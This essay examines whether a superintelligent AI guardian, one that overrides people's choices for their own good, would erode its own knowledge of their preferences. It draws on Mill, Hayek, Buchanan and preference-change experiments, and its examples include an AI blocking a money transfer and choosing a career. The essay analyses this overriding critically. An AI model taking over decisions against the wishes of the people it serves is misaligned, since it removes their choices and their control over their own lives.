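# Would an AI that decides for people lose its knowledge of what they want?

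## What an AI guardian is and why its knowledge matters

An AI guardian is an AI system that makes decisions for a person's own good and can override that person's choices. Suppose Maria lets such a system run her finances. She decides to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, but the system predicts that she will regret it and leaves the money where it is. If it had warned her and then made the transfer, it would have been an adviser. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed "choice engines", AI tools that would also be advisers because they would steer shoppers without deciding for them.

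Guardians can differ greatly in how much they decide. One might step in twice in a person's lifetime, over a ruinous loan or a dangerous drug, while another might choose the person's diet, job, friends and holidays. The more a guardian decides, the fewer choices the person makes, and the less anyone can learn about the person from those choices.

Philosophers discuss this kind of arrangement as paternalism, which Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, defines roughly as interference with a person's liberty or autonomy for her good. Most definitions add that the person has not consented. Under those definitions, an AI guardian is not always paternalistic. Grill gives the case of someone who appoints a guardian to take over if she becomes incapacitated, and who cannot later revoke the appointment. If her consent was valid, the guardian can interfere with her for her good without paternalism. Consent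 matters a great deal to whether guardianship is legitimate, but much less to what the guardian knows, because the system makes the selection instead of Maria whether or not she consented.

### Preferences, interests and the evidence for them

A preference is a person's ranking of options. Some preferences are settled. Maria, for example, has drunk tea at breakfast for thirty years and would choose it over coffee tomorrow. Other preferences are vague or have not formed yet. Maria has never been to Lisbon, so she may have no ranking of its districts as places to live.

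A person's interests are what is good for her, and on most views preferences are only part of that. Barnes (2024), in *Repudiated Preferences*, gives the example of a diner who prefers the blueberry pancake to the buttermilk one because he does not know that he has a deadly allergy to blueberries. Barnes also describes conflicting preferences, such as those of a man who prefers smoking to not smoking but also prefers not having lung cancer to having it. A guardian that gave people whatever they ranked highest at the moment would serve both men badly.

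No one can observe a person's ranking of options directly, so economists often infer it from what the person chooses. They call the inferred ranking revealed preference. If Maria takes a rye loaf when a white loaf of the same price lies beside it, an observer infers that she prefers rye. The method is easy to use and often reliable, but the inference can be wrong (she may be buying for a neighbour), and it can't show how she ranks options she was never offered.

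It also assumes that the preference existed before the observer arrived. An endogenous preference is one that the process under study has produced or changed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI systems recommend, persuade and alter the choice environment while they respond to it. Revealed preferences are therefore not always independent evidence of welfare, because a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. For example, a music service might play a listener one genre for a year until she comes to like it, and then correctly infer that she does.

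Human institutions can create endogenous preferences too. Barnes imagines a high school student who enjoys tinkering with electronics and would have apprenticed as an electrician if left alone. His school uses nudges, changes in how it presents the options, to move all its pupils towards college. He goes, and once there he sincerely prefers college to the apprenticeship. Barnes objects that the nudge took away his freedom to plan his own life, even though he came to approve of the result. A survey of the student at twenty would also be weak evidence that the school had given him what he wanted. It would record his preference accurately, but the school's policy had produced that preference.

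### Who knows a person's interests best

The best-known argument from knowledge against paternalism is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others but not for the adult's own good. Part of his defence was that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else" about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to reason from general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false, and even true ones are easy to misapply to someone whose situation they see only from outside. Mill added that society's interest in a person's well-being is slight and indirect compared with his own. He concluded that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

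Mill accepted that people can misjudge their own interests. In Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten treats Mill's claim that a person knows his own interests best as a presumption that evidence can defeat. Mill himself excluded children. He would also let a passer-by seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not know about the danger and does not want to fall into the river. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill conceded that uneducated people are poor judges of the value of education. He proposed that government offer schooling and similar services, and leave adults free to use them or not.

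Ten's discussion of seat belts shows which part of self-knowledge is hardest for an outsider to match. Defenders of compulsory belts say that the rule is a trivial imposition and that driving without a belt brings no benefit in proportion to the risk, whereas mountain climbing may well be worth its dangers. Ten replies on Mill's behalf that outsiders credit climbers with a large benefit because they admire them, and credit unbelted drivers with almost none because they don't. Outsiders may know the accident statistics exactly, but they don't know how much weight this driver gives to comfort against risk, so they use their own weights without noticing. In Maria's case, anyone can look up the failure rate of new restaurants, but it is harder for an outsider to know how much it means to her to have backed her friend.

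The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Textbook economics, he observed, works out the best allocation from known preferences and known resources, but no single mind ever has that information. It exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals, and it includes the relative importance of their ends, which only they know. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, an estate agent knows what has come up for sale this week, and a manager knows that a machine is standing idle.

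Hayek also argued that a central planner could not simply collect this knowledge. To send it to the centre, people must turn it into statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. The decision may depend on exactly those details. Circumstances also keep changing, so even a complete report would be out of date when it arrived. The planner therefore has to find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

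Mill wrote about interference with an individual and Hayek about economic planning, but they shared the premise that the knowledge needed for a good decision is close to the person, and that a distant authority cannot get enough of it. In economics, James Buchanan went further and argued that the knowledge might not exist until the person chooses, an idea neither Mill nor Hayek had made central. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman later used a Hayekian knowledge problem to argue against nudging.

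The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill had been far too hopeful about people's ability to judge and pursue their own interests. Hart was responding to a British dispute over the Wolfenden committee's 1957 recommendation that the law stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin opposed the change because he thought such acts damaged society's morals. Hart supported it. He rejected enforcing morality but was prepared to accept protecting people from themselves. As Grill summarises his reply to Mill, Hart listed several ways in which people fail to judge or pursue their interests: they attend too little to consequences, they act on passing desires, they suffer from inner compulsions, and other people subtly manipulate them. Behavioural economists have since added many biases to that list.

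Hart's observations are hard to deny, but it is less clear how far they damage Mill's argument, which was comparative. Even if Maria often misjudges her interests, an official in the capital may not judge them better, and officials have passing desires and biases of their own. Barnes makes a version of this point about inconsistent preferences. When a man both wants and does not want to save money, a policymaker is no better placed than he is to decide which want is the mistake. As long as the only possible guardians are other human beings with limited time and second-hand information, Mill can accept nearly everything Hart says and still hold that people should mostly decide for themselves.

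### What a superintelligence does to the argument

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. As a guardian, it would differ greatly from Mill's public or Hayek's planning board. It could build a detailed model of Maria from her messages, purchases, medical history, sleep and years of conversation, so it would not need to rely on general presumptions. It could also use her circumstances without first reducing them to statistics. The problem Hayek identified came from the limits of human planners and of the reports that reach them. A system that attended to each of a billion people separately, and updated its model of each by the minute, would avoid much of that problem.

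The system would not have to be omniscient either. Mill's claim is comparative, so to defeat it the system only has to know Maria's interests better than she does on the matter at hand, and Hart's list suggests that this is sometimes easy. It might remember how she felt after her last two investments more accurately than she does. It might see that she makes generous offers when she is lonely and withdraws them within the week. Hart had shown that people are fallible judges of their own good, but the reply to Mill still needed a better judge, which a superintelligence could be.

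The challenge is that one reason not to override people for their own good would not apply to a superintelligent guardian. The reason is that whoever overrides people will know their interests less well than they do, but a superintelligence would know those interests better.

The second step is open to doubt. Some of what Maria knows about herself may not appear in any record, and how she weighs friendship against money is harder to observe than her bank balance. But this doubt is about the quality of the system's information, so it shrinks as the system improves. A defence of free choice that depends on guardians staying ignorant looks insecure, and it seems wiser to ask what would follow if the second step were true.

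Other objections to guardianship would survive. Mill thought that people who cannot act on their own judgment lose some of their mental powers through lack of use, and that coercion degrades them to some extent. Neither objection depends on the coercer being wrong about anything. Barnes notes that many people value autonomy apart from any good it does them. But accepting these objections means accepting some worse outcomes for the sake of development or self-rule, so a reader who cares only about how well Maria's life goes may reject them. Only the argument from self-knowledge could persuade such a reader, and superintelligence could undermine that argument.

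AI researchers have begun to address paternalism directly. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that this work has concentrated on preventing harm, and they want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well. They warn that the project "risks morphing into paternalism" if it neglects the variety of ways in which people live well. For instance, a system might carry hidden views about the good life and push its users towards them in the name of benevolence. Their safeguard is to let people and communities set the goals. A user may authorise a system to hold her to her own long-term aims, which they call consented guidance. They contrast this with "technocratic imposition", in which someone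 else defines or enforces the aims.

That safeguard settles who has the authority to say what a good life for Maria is. It rests on the assumption that she will keep having aims of her own that a system can consult, and Mill gives a reason to examine that assumption. According to another of Ten's chapters on Victorian Web, Mill thought that people who make choices develop a character, meaning that their desires and feelings come from their own conscious choices and not simply from outside.

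If Mill was at least partly right about this, one argument against guardianship holds even if the superintelligence starts out knowing what people want. People form some of their preferences by choosing, so a guardian that chooses for them may stop or distort the process that produces the evidence it needs. Acting on its knowledge of what they want could then make that knowledge less accurate over time.

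## The argument that deciding for people undermines knowledge of what they want

The argument has five premises:

1. A guardian's claim to decide for a person rests on knowing her interests better than she does.
2. Her interests depend partly on her preferences.
3. She forms some of those preferences by choosing.
4. A guardian that decides for her removes some of the choices by which she would have formed them.
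5. No other evidence fully makes good the loss.

If all five are true, a guardian that decides more for a person will know less about her interests than if it had left her to choose, and so will have a weaker reason to decide for her.

Hayek's planner had knowledge that went out of date because circumstances kept changing. Even if a guardian began with an excellent model of a person, its own decisions could make that model outdated by changing what there is to know about them.

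A defender of guardianship could resist any of the premises. Someone who appoints a guardian because paperwork bores her is not relying on its superior knowledge. Someone who thinks that health and friendship are good for people whatever they prefer will give preferences a smaller role in determining people's interests, or none. The claim that people form preferences by choosing is a psychological one, and it applies to only some preferences. Maria, who has drunk tea for thirty years, will still prefer it if a guardian makes her breakfast. The number of formative choices that a guardian removes depends on how much it decides and what about. A guardian that only renews Maria's car insurance every year probably removes none.

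The premise about other evidence looks the most open to challenge. A guardian that no longer sees what people choose can still listen to them, measure their reactions and compare them with others, and a superintelligence might predict the missing choices. The premise can still be true if this evidence is useful but leaves some gap in what the guardian knows. The size of that gap depends on what exactly has gone wrong.

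### A guardian that picks a career

Daniel is nineteen and has been offered a place on a nursing degree and a joinery apprenticeship. His AI guardian has his school record, his medical history and years of his conversations, and it predicts that nursing will suit him better. It enrols him and turns down the apprenticeship. From then on, its knowledge of what Daniel wants can fail in three ways.

By deciding for Daniel, the guardian may miss an observation of what he wants. Suppose Daniel did prefer joinery that day, because he dreads night shifts and has never told anyone. If he had chosen for himself, the guardian would have seen that preference. This is an ordinary gap in the data, which the guardian might fill by asking him about night shifts.

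The guardian's decisions may shape the preferences it later observes. Five years later Daniel is a nurse. He says he likes the work, and when a friend offers him a job in a workshop he declines. The guardian has understood him correctly. But the assignment is the reason he is good at nursing and most of his friends are nurses. If the guardian had sent him to the workshop, he might now be declining a place on a nursing course just as firmly. Like the college student in Barnes's example, he has a preference that the policy helped to produce, so his contentment is weak evidence that the policy was right. More reports from Daniel would not help much, because they would all come from the life the guardian picked. A comparison with similar people whom no guardian had assigned would help more. A guardian that overlooked the problem would count Daniel as a success and assign careers with growing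 confidence, while learning very little about whether its assignments were good.

Daniel may never have formed a preference. Suppose that at nineteen he hadn't ranked the two careers. To choose, he would have spent a day on a ward and a week in a workshop, argued with his father about money, and found out whether making things mattered more to him than a secure job. He would then have had a preference, and probably some wider views about work and security that he could have used again at thirty. The guardian's decision made all of that unnecessary. No questionnaire could have detected his preference when the guardian decided, because he didn't have one. He has only a counterfactual preference, the one he would have formed if the guardian had left the choice to him.

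Only the unformed preference depends on the premise that people form preferences by choosing. Daniel could have hidden a taste from his guardian even if his tastes had been fixed since birth, and he could grow to like an assigned job just by doing it.

If Daniel never formed a view about joinery, the guardian's list of his present preferences is still complete, though shorter than it would have been, because there is no such view to know. But the guardian claimed to know that nursing was better for Daniel than joinery, and that comparison includes a life in which he would have cared about different things. It would also be odd to credit a guardian with excellent knowledge because it had left so little to know. Whether preferences that Daniel never formed bear on his interests at all is a harder question, and the answer depends on which preferences count.

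### Buchanan's omniscient designer

James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, thought that even an omniscient planner could not know a preference before someone had formed it. He was responding to an essay by Norman Barry, who had written that the order of a market appears to be the product of an all-knowing mind. Economists who talk this way assume that each person already has a complete utility function, a formula that scores every option by how much she prefers it. On that assumption, a designer who knew everyone's formula and resources could work out what people would buy and sell, and decree the same result.

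In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), Buchanan denied that people have utility functions before they choose. After someone has made a series of choices, an economist can describe them as if they maximised a function, but the process of choosing generated that function. People entering a market do not yet know what they will choose, and Buchanan concluded that it is therefore "logically impossible for an omniscient designer to know" what they will choose, unless we rule out freedom of the will.

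The note is about a page long, and Buchanan had explained the idea more fully in a 1979 essay, "Natural and Artifactual Man". In passages that appear in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), he says that someone who spends time and money on acquiring knowledge is investing in becoming a different person, with a different utility function, and that it is misleading to treat the spending as a way to raise the income of the person she already is. He also denies that individuals have well-defined objectives "that exist independently of choices themselves". Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, takes him to mean that a choice is the last stage in inventing a preference. On this view, Daniel's week in the workshop would have been part of how he acquired a taste for joinery, rather than a way to discover one he already had.

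Some economists would reach a similar result by definition. Rizzo explains that in strict revealed-preference theory, preferences are nothing more than choices, so a person has no preference where they make no choice. Daniel's guardian would then have an empty record, but we would learn nothing about Daniel. Buchanan's claim, by contrast, is about what happens in people's minds over time, and it could turn out to be false.

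He did not think all choices are like this. Buchanan and Vanberg (2002), in *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism*, separate creative choices, which create something new, from reactive ones, in which people respond to changed circumstances in fairly predictable ways. They argue that central planning would fail even if the planners were perfect altruists who knew everything about the present, because people have not yet made their creative choices. A benevolent superintelligence would be close to that planner. The distinction narrows the argument, since a guardian that took over only reactive choices would lose little. But Buchanan and Vanberg hold that anyone can act creatively if he wants to, so the guardian could not be sure beforehand which choices were safe to take over.

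Leaving people alone does not guarantee creative choices either. In *James Buchanan on the Nature of Choice*, Lewis and Dold (2019) argue that Buchanan needed to say more about which social structures help or hinder such choices. If Daniel's father is domineering and the family has no savings, Daniel's own choice at nineteen may reflect little except those pressures. In that case, the guardian destroys less evidence of what Daniel wants than the argument suggests.

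### Whether the argument needs free will

Buchanan's claim of logical impossibility depends heavily on his proviso. Russo (2023), in *The God of the Market*, objects that the claim rests on the strongly disputed premise that no one can foreknow a free choice. Martin Luther accepted this premise but concluded that people have no free will, because God foreknows everything. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina rejected the premise. He thought there are truths about what each person would freely do in each possible situation, and that God knows all of them. If Molina was right, it may be true that Daniel, left to himself that September, would freely have chosen joinery, and an omniscient designer would know it.

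A secular reader can reject the premise too. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Buchanan seems to have thought otherwise. In a passage from the 1979 essay, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he writes that explaining choices by genes or social environment "removes the elements of freedom and responsibility". Few philosophers share that view. In the 2020 figures that PhilPeople compares with its 2009 survey, about 63% of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. About 13% favoured libertarianism, which here means the view that people have free will but would not if determinism were true.

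The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is closer to Buchanan. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he finds it hard to see why anyone would say that a system has free will if an outsider could completely predict it in practice. He grants that many people would still call their own actions free as long as they had chosen them.

The argument about guardians doesn't depend on any of this. Russo suggests a weaker version of Buchanan's claim, that the state is not omniscient, whatever God may know. The same is true of a superintelligence. If Daniel would have formed his preference by choosing, no record from before the choice contains it. A guardian that prevents the choice therefore has to work out how he would have chosen, including what he would have noticed in the workshop and what he would have made of his father's advice. That is harder than detecting a preference he already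 has, even if earlier causes determine every step. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciding itself, though this leaves many particular decisions easy to predict. The task also gets harder with time. When Daniel is thirty, the guardian has to estimate what he would want if he had spent the last ten years making his own choices and been shaped by them.

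The weaker version is less general than Buchanan's claim, which, if sound, would apply to any guardian. The weaker version applies only to the extent that the guardian's predictions are wrong, so it might not apply to a guardian that predicts well enough.

### How outside control changes what people value

A guardian may also change how people manage themselves, and with that the evidence about what they value. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, wrote about governments that try to correct people's mistakes with measures such as taxes on fatty food or automatic enrolment in savings plans. The aim of these policies is to help people by their own standards. To do that, Rizzo and Whitman argue, a policymaker needs to know:

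- people's true preferences
- the strength of each of their biases
- what they already do to correct themselves
- how the biases interact
- how the policy will weaken people's own efforts
- how all of this varies across the population

Interactions between a person's biases are a problem by themselves. A man who gives too little weight to the future may smoke too much, but if he also overestimates the dangers of smoking, he may smoke too little by his own standards.

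A superintelligent guardian would find parts of this list easier than a government does. Rizzo and Whitman observe that the ideal tax on potato chips would differ for each eater, and they dismiss individual taxes as impractical. A system that knew each eater well could set them. But Rizzo and Whitman also argue that no amount of data can settle which of a person's conflicting preferences is the true one. Better data about people as they are now also would not stop a policy from changing them.

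For that last point they draw on experiments by the psychologists Ayelet Fishbach and Yaacov Trope. In one, students were offered a test of their night-time mental abilities, at either nine in the evening or one in the morning, and half were offered twenty dollars to take it. Students who weren't offered money rated the test as more important, apparently to talk themselves into an inconvenient task, but those offered money did not. In another experiment, students talked up the value of a boring reading test only when they decided about it without the pressure of having the experimenter present.

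Rizzo and Whitman conclude that outside control partly replaces self-control. The studies also bear more directly on guardianship, because paying the students changed the valuations that a guardian would want to consult. An observer who paid them and then asked how much the test mattered to them would have recorded a lower value than they would have given unpaid. Taking a test at night is a small matter, though, and the studies don't show how far the effect extends to careers or marriages.

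Rizzo and Whitman's claim about the long run is less secure. They compare self-control to a muscle and infer that people who rely on outside control will lose some of their self-control, even in parts of life that the policy does not cover. In an experiment they present as representative, two weeks of practicing self-control improved some participants' performance on a later task. The experiment did not test whether self-control weakens when someone else takes over the effort, and Rizzo and Whitman acknowledge that they found no direct studies of how policy affects self-control. Psychologists have also had trouble replicating the broader finding that using self-control on one task depletes it for the next.

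### The drift towards agreement

The dispute has recently extended to AI. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can help people overcome missing information and biases while preserving their freedom to choose. Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, where he predicts what he calls constitutional drift. On his account, a person's preferences are her own when she first consults the engine. She accepts its advice about a car, then about insurance and a job, and her later preferences partly reflect that advice. Eventually she wants what the engine recommends, while the engine still bases its recommendations on what she wants.

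In Daniel's case the guardian contaminated one preference. McCord imagines the same thing happening to nearly all of a person's preferences. The user would agree with the engine more each year, but her agreement would eventually stop being an independent check on its advice. An outsider might still take it as evidence that the engine was becoming more accurate.

McCord also argues that Sunstein misreads Hayek by treating dispersed knowledge as something that AI could collect. According to McCord, this knowledge arises as people deal with uncertainty, bear the consequences and adjust, so a system that decides for them has nothing to collect. This is close to Buchanan's position, although McCord attributes it to Hayek.

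Choice engines are advisers, and a user who ignores the advice still provides some independent evidence of what she wants. A guardian that overrides her loses that evidence too, so if McCord is right about engines, guardians have a worse problem. But he gives no direct evidence of the drift. The studies he cites are about performance and people's awareness of it. In one, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams taken without it. In another, experienced developers believed that AI assistants had made them faster when they had become slower. As he describes them, neither study measured whether anyone's preferences had changed.

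The Cosmos Institute essay also describes a ratchet that complicates the argument's conclusion. The more a person defers to the engine, the less she practices judging, and the further ahead of her the engine gets. The guardian was supposed to decide because it knew her interests better than she did. After ten years of guardianship, the guardian knows less about what Daniel wants, but he may be even less sure than it is. If so, its lead over him has not shrunk, and he might choose badly if it suddenly handed everything back. The case against guardianship depends on comparing the guardian with Daniel as he would be if he had been choosing all along. The argument is therefore a better reason not to start guardianship, or to hand choices back gradually, than to let him overrule the guardian tomorrow.

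### How this differs from objections about autonomy and skill

Many people think it is wrong to override an adult for his own good, even if the person overriding him makes no mistakes. McCord, for example, argues that a person rules herself only if she is the author of the standards by which she judges her options, and that an engine with excellent judgment can displace those standards as easily as one with poor judgment. Buchanan also wanted to judge arrangements by their process rather than their results, and in the 1979 essay he proposed dropping the instrumental defence of liberty. Rizzo, who admires the essay, suspects that many will think this unwise.

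The argument from lost knowledge is instrumental. It counts against guardianship only because Daniel's life may go worse if the guardian does not know enough about what he wants. If the guardian knew every choice Daniel would have made and every preference he would have formed, the argument would fail, but the objection from autonomy would still stand.

Mill's worry that people lose mental powers they don't use is also separate, although McCord relies on both. Daniel could keep his judgment sharp by choosing his own flat, friends and holidays, and his guardian would still not know what he would have come to want from work. A woman of sixty with settled tastes could hand over her finances and forget how to read a balance sheet, and her guardian could still know what she wants years later. But the loss of skill makes the loss of knowledge harder to repair. A guardian that cannot watch people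 choose has to rely more on what they tell it, and people out of practice at judging their options will probably give it worse answers.

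## Whether choosing forms preferences

Psychologists have been testing whether choices change preferences since the 1950s, mostly with minor choices, such as those between art prints, holiday destinations or photographs of faces. How far their results support the argument about guardians depends on what it means to form a preference by choosing, and researchers have meant at least three different things by that.

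### Discovering, constructing and having chosen

Suppose Daniel spends his week in the joinery workshop and comes out preferring joinery to nursing. He may have discovered a taste he already had. *Does choice change preferences* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes a line of work in economics, associated with Charles Plott, which holds that people discover their true tastes only by consuming things. If so, Daniel's choices matter because they determine what he tries, and a guardian that chose for him could make up for much of the loss by sending him to the workshop.

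Alternatively, Daniel may have constructed the preference when he had to decide. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research by Paul Slovic and others which suggests that people often assemble preferences on the spot. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, even if the two figures are equivalent. Their apparent preferences also change with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. This is the closest of the three ideas to Buchanan's, since Daniel would have had no ranking of the two careers until he needed one. However, it also weakens the argument, because losing a preference that depends on how someone worded the question may not matter much.

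The third possibility is that Daniel likes joinery more because he chose it. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, he feels discomfort because nursing's good points clash with his decision to turn it down, so he comes to think less of them. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they would learn what a stranger likes. Dan Ariely and Michael Norton developed this idea in a 2008 article on how actions create preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate it with a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but forgets that she was in a rush, or that the shop had a promotion, and infers that she likes it. She buys it again and takes that as more evidence that she likes it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Ariely and Norton for the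 view that behaviour often comes before a preference and produces it.

Most of the experiments concern this third possibility, because it is the easiest to isolate in a laboratory.

### The free-choice experiment and its flaw

Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. A participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. For fifty years most psychologists took this widening gap, which they call the spreading of alternatives, as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked.

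Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) showed that the gap can appear even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings and rankings are noisy. Suppose Beth ranks fifteen ice creams and puts Rocky Road seventh and Chocolate Chip ninth, although she likes Chocolate Chip slightly more. If she has to choose between them, she will probably take Chocolate Chip. If she ranks all fifteen again, Chocolate Chip will probably rise, because the first ranking placed it too low. The experimenter sees the chosen item rise and concludes that the choice raised it, but the choice only revealed which way the first ranking was wrong. About a quarter of participants in these studies choose the item they had ranked lower.

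A similar mistake can affect experiments that don't use rankings. Egan, Santos and Bloom had children choose between two of three items that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item and the third. The children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who had made no first choice. Rejecting the item seemed to have made them like it less. But Chen and Risen point out that a child who takes A over B has revealed something about her tastes. If she prefers A to B, her full order of preference is ABC, ACB or CAB, and C is above B in two of those three. A child whose tastes never changed would therefore take B over C only about a third of the time, which is close to the 37% that Egan and colleagues saw.

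Chen and Risen also tested their objection on eighty students, who ranked fifteen art prints. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranked all fifteen again. The others ranked the prints twice before making that choice. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average when the choice came between the rankings and by 1.75 places when it came after both, a difference that was not statistically significant. A choice cannot affect a ranking made before it, so most of the apparent effect must have had another cause.

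Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem Chen and Risen offered in support is mathematically incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. The experiment does not depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also reproduced the problem in a computer simulation, where they fixed each simulated participant's true preferences and added noise to the ratings. The gap appeared even though those preferences never changed, and it was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, a pattern psychologists had treated as a sign of dissonance.

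This objection is about whether choosing changes a preference afterwards. It doesn't explain how the students came to prefer one print to another. They may have had those preferences already, or formed them while handling and ranking the prints.

### What the corrected experiments found

Researchers have since used designs that avoid the flaw. Chen and Risen's own design compares people who choose before the second rating with people who choose after it. Blind-choice designs make people think they are choosing while preventing their existing tastes from guiding them.

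Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference*, ran a blind-choice experiment with 21 adults. The participants first rated how happy they would be to holiday in each of eighty places. The screen then flashed strings of symbols, which the participants believed were pairs of place names shown too briefly to read. They pressed a button to choose between them, and the computer then revealed two destinations. When the participants rated the places again, their ratings of the ones they thought they had chosen rose by a small fraction of a point on a six-point scale. Their ratings of the rejected places did not change.

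In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, Sharot and colleagues had a computer openly pick the destination. Ratings did not change significantly in either. Of the experiments discussed here, these are the closest to guardianship, because the participants knew that a machine had decided for them. But the evidence is thin because the samples were small, the holidays were hypothetical, and even in the blind-choice group the difference in rating changes between chosen and rejected places did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

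Pooling studies gives a firmer answer. Izuma and Murayama combined the four studies that they thought had dealt with the flaw and found an effect of d = 0.26, where d measures the difference in standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis that ignored the flaw had estimated 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies covering 2,191 people and estimated d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that publication bias explained the result. In a simple comparison of two groups, an effect of that size would put the average person in one group above about 66% of the other. So choosing something probably does make people like it more, though by less than psychologists used to think.

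Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not find this effect in choices between monetary gambles with real payments. People first chose between a target gamble and one that was plainly better or plainly worse, which let the experimenters randomly determine whether participants took or rejected the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new gamble that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. If taking the target had made it more attractive, people who had taken it should have chosen it more often the second time. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had taken the targets later chose them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

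This large, preregistered test is good evidence that the effect is small or absent when people can see exactly what each option offers. It is weaker evidence about choices like Daniel's. Someone who takes the obviously better gamble gives up nothing and learns nothing about her own tastes, so neither dissonance nor self-perception is likely to change her preferences much. Similarly, as Kanwal and Tran read the literature, choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with.

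Nobody has shown clearly how long the changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an older study in which people's ratings of books stayed shifted for at least half an hour, and another in which ratings of jobs were back to normal after ninety minutes. Both studies came before Chen and Risen's objection. Sharot later found changes that seemed to persist for three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt the comparison, because people in the control condition made their choices three years later than the others. They add that Sharot reported no significant difference between the two conditions at that point.

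A more basic difficulty in applying these results to guardians is that a blind choice leaves out everything people do to decide. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, who ran the face experiments below, pass on a complaint that it is hardly a choice, because nobody compares the options. This matters here because Daniel was supposed to form his preference by comparing the options. The blind-choice experiments measure how much a finished choice adds to someone's liking for an option, but not what he would have worked out while deciding.

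### Believing that one chose

A choice may affect people's preferences even if they only believe they made it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed forty people pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those who mentioned something odd only at the end. In the other cases, they accepted the wrong face and explained why they had preferred it. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

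The participants later chose between the same pairs again, this time without swaps. If the experimenter had given them the face they picked, they picked it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time, or 43.8% if they hadn't noticed the swap. They also rated the faces they had rejected higher after swaps than in normal trials, even when they saw each face by itself at the end of the experiment.

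Johansson and colleagues considered whether people had just grown used to a face they had held for longer. In a second experiment, some participants looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it. They stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had received a swapped face. The difference was statistically significant, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people's preferences change because they believe they made a choice, rather than because of the choice itself. They could not separate the effect of that belief from the effect of explaining the choice, because everyone who received a swapped face also explained why they liked it.

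Bem's theory fits choice blindness well. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* likewise treats choice blindness, including a version with secretly switched jams, as a sign that people infer the reasons for their choices afterwards. Johansson and colleagues argue against the idea that participants who were so easily fooled never had a preference about the faces. They point out that the same people were highly consistent when nobody interfered, and that similar tricks work on people's answers to moral questions in current politics, where it would be strange to say that those who miss the switch have no views.

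This is a problem for the premise about choosing. If believing that you chose something is enough to make you prefer it, a guardian could pick Maria's holiday, persuade her that she had picked it herself, and she would come to prefer it. Her preference would be sincere and she could give reasons for it, but the guardian would have learned nothing about which holiday she would have picked. The part of a preference that comes from having chosen can therefore attach to almost any option, including one that somebody else selected. That part carries little information about the person, so a guardian who loses it loses little knowledge.

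Maria may still be slightly worse off when the guardian picks Lisbon for her, because she might have enjoyed it a little more if she had picked it herself. But a guardian could know this and allow for it, just as it could allow for her enjoying a meal less when she has a cold.

### Learning from free and imposed choices

People also learn what they like from how things turn out, and free choice biases this learning. *A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice* (Cockburn, Collins and Frank, 2014) starts from the finding that people prefer options they have freely chosen over equally valued options they have not. It attributes this preference to the way people learn from rewards.

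In the usual model, a learner keeps an estimate V of what an option is worth. After each outcome r, she moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new V = V + a × (r − V)

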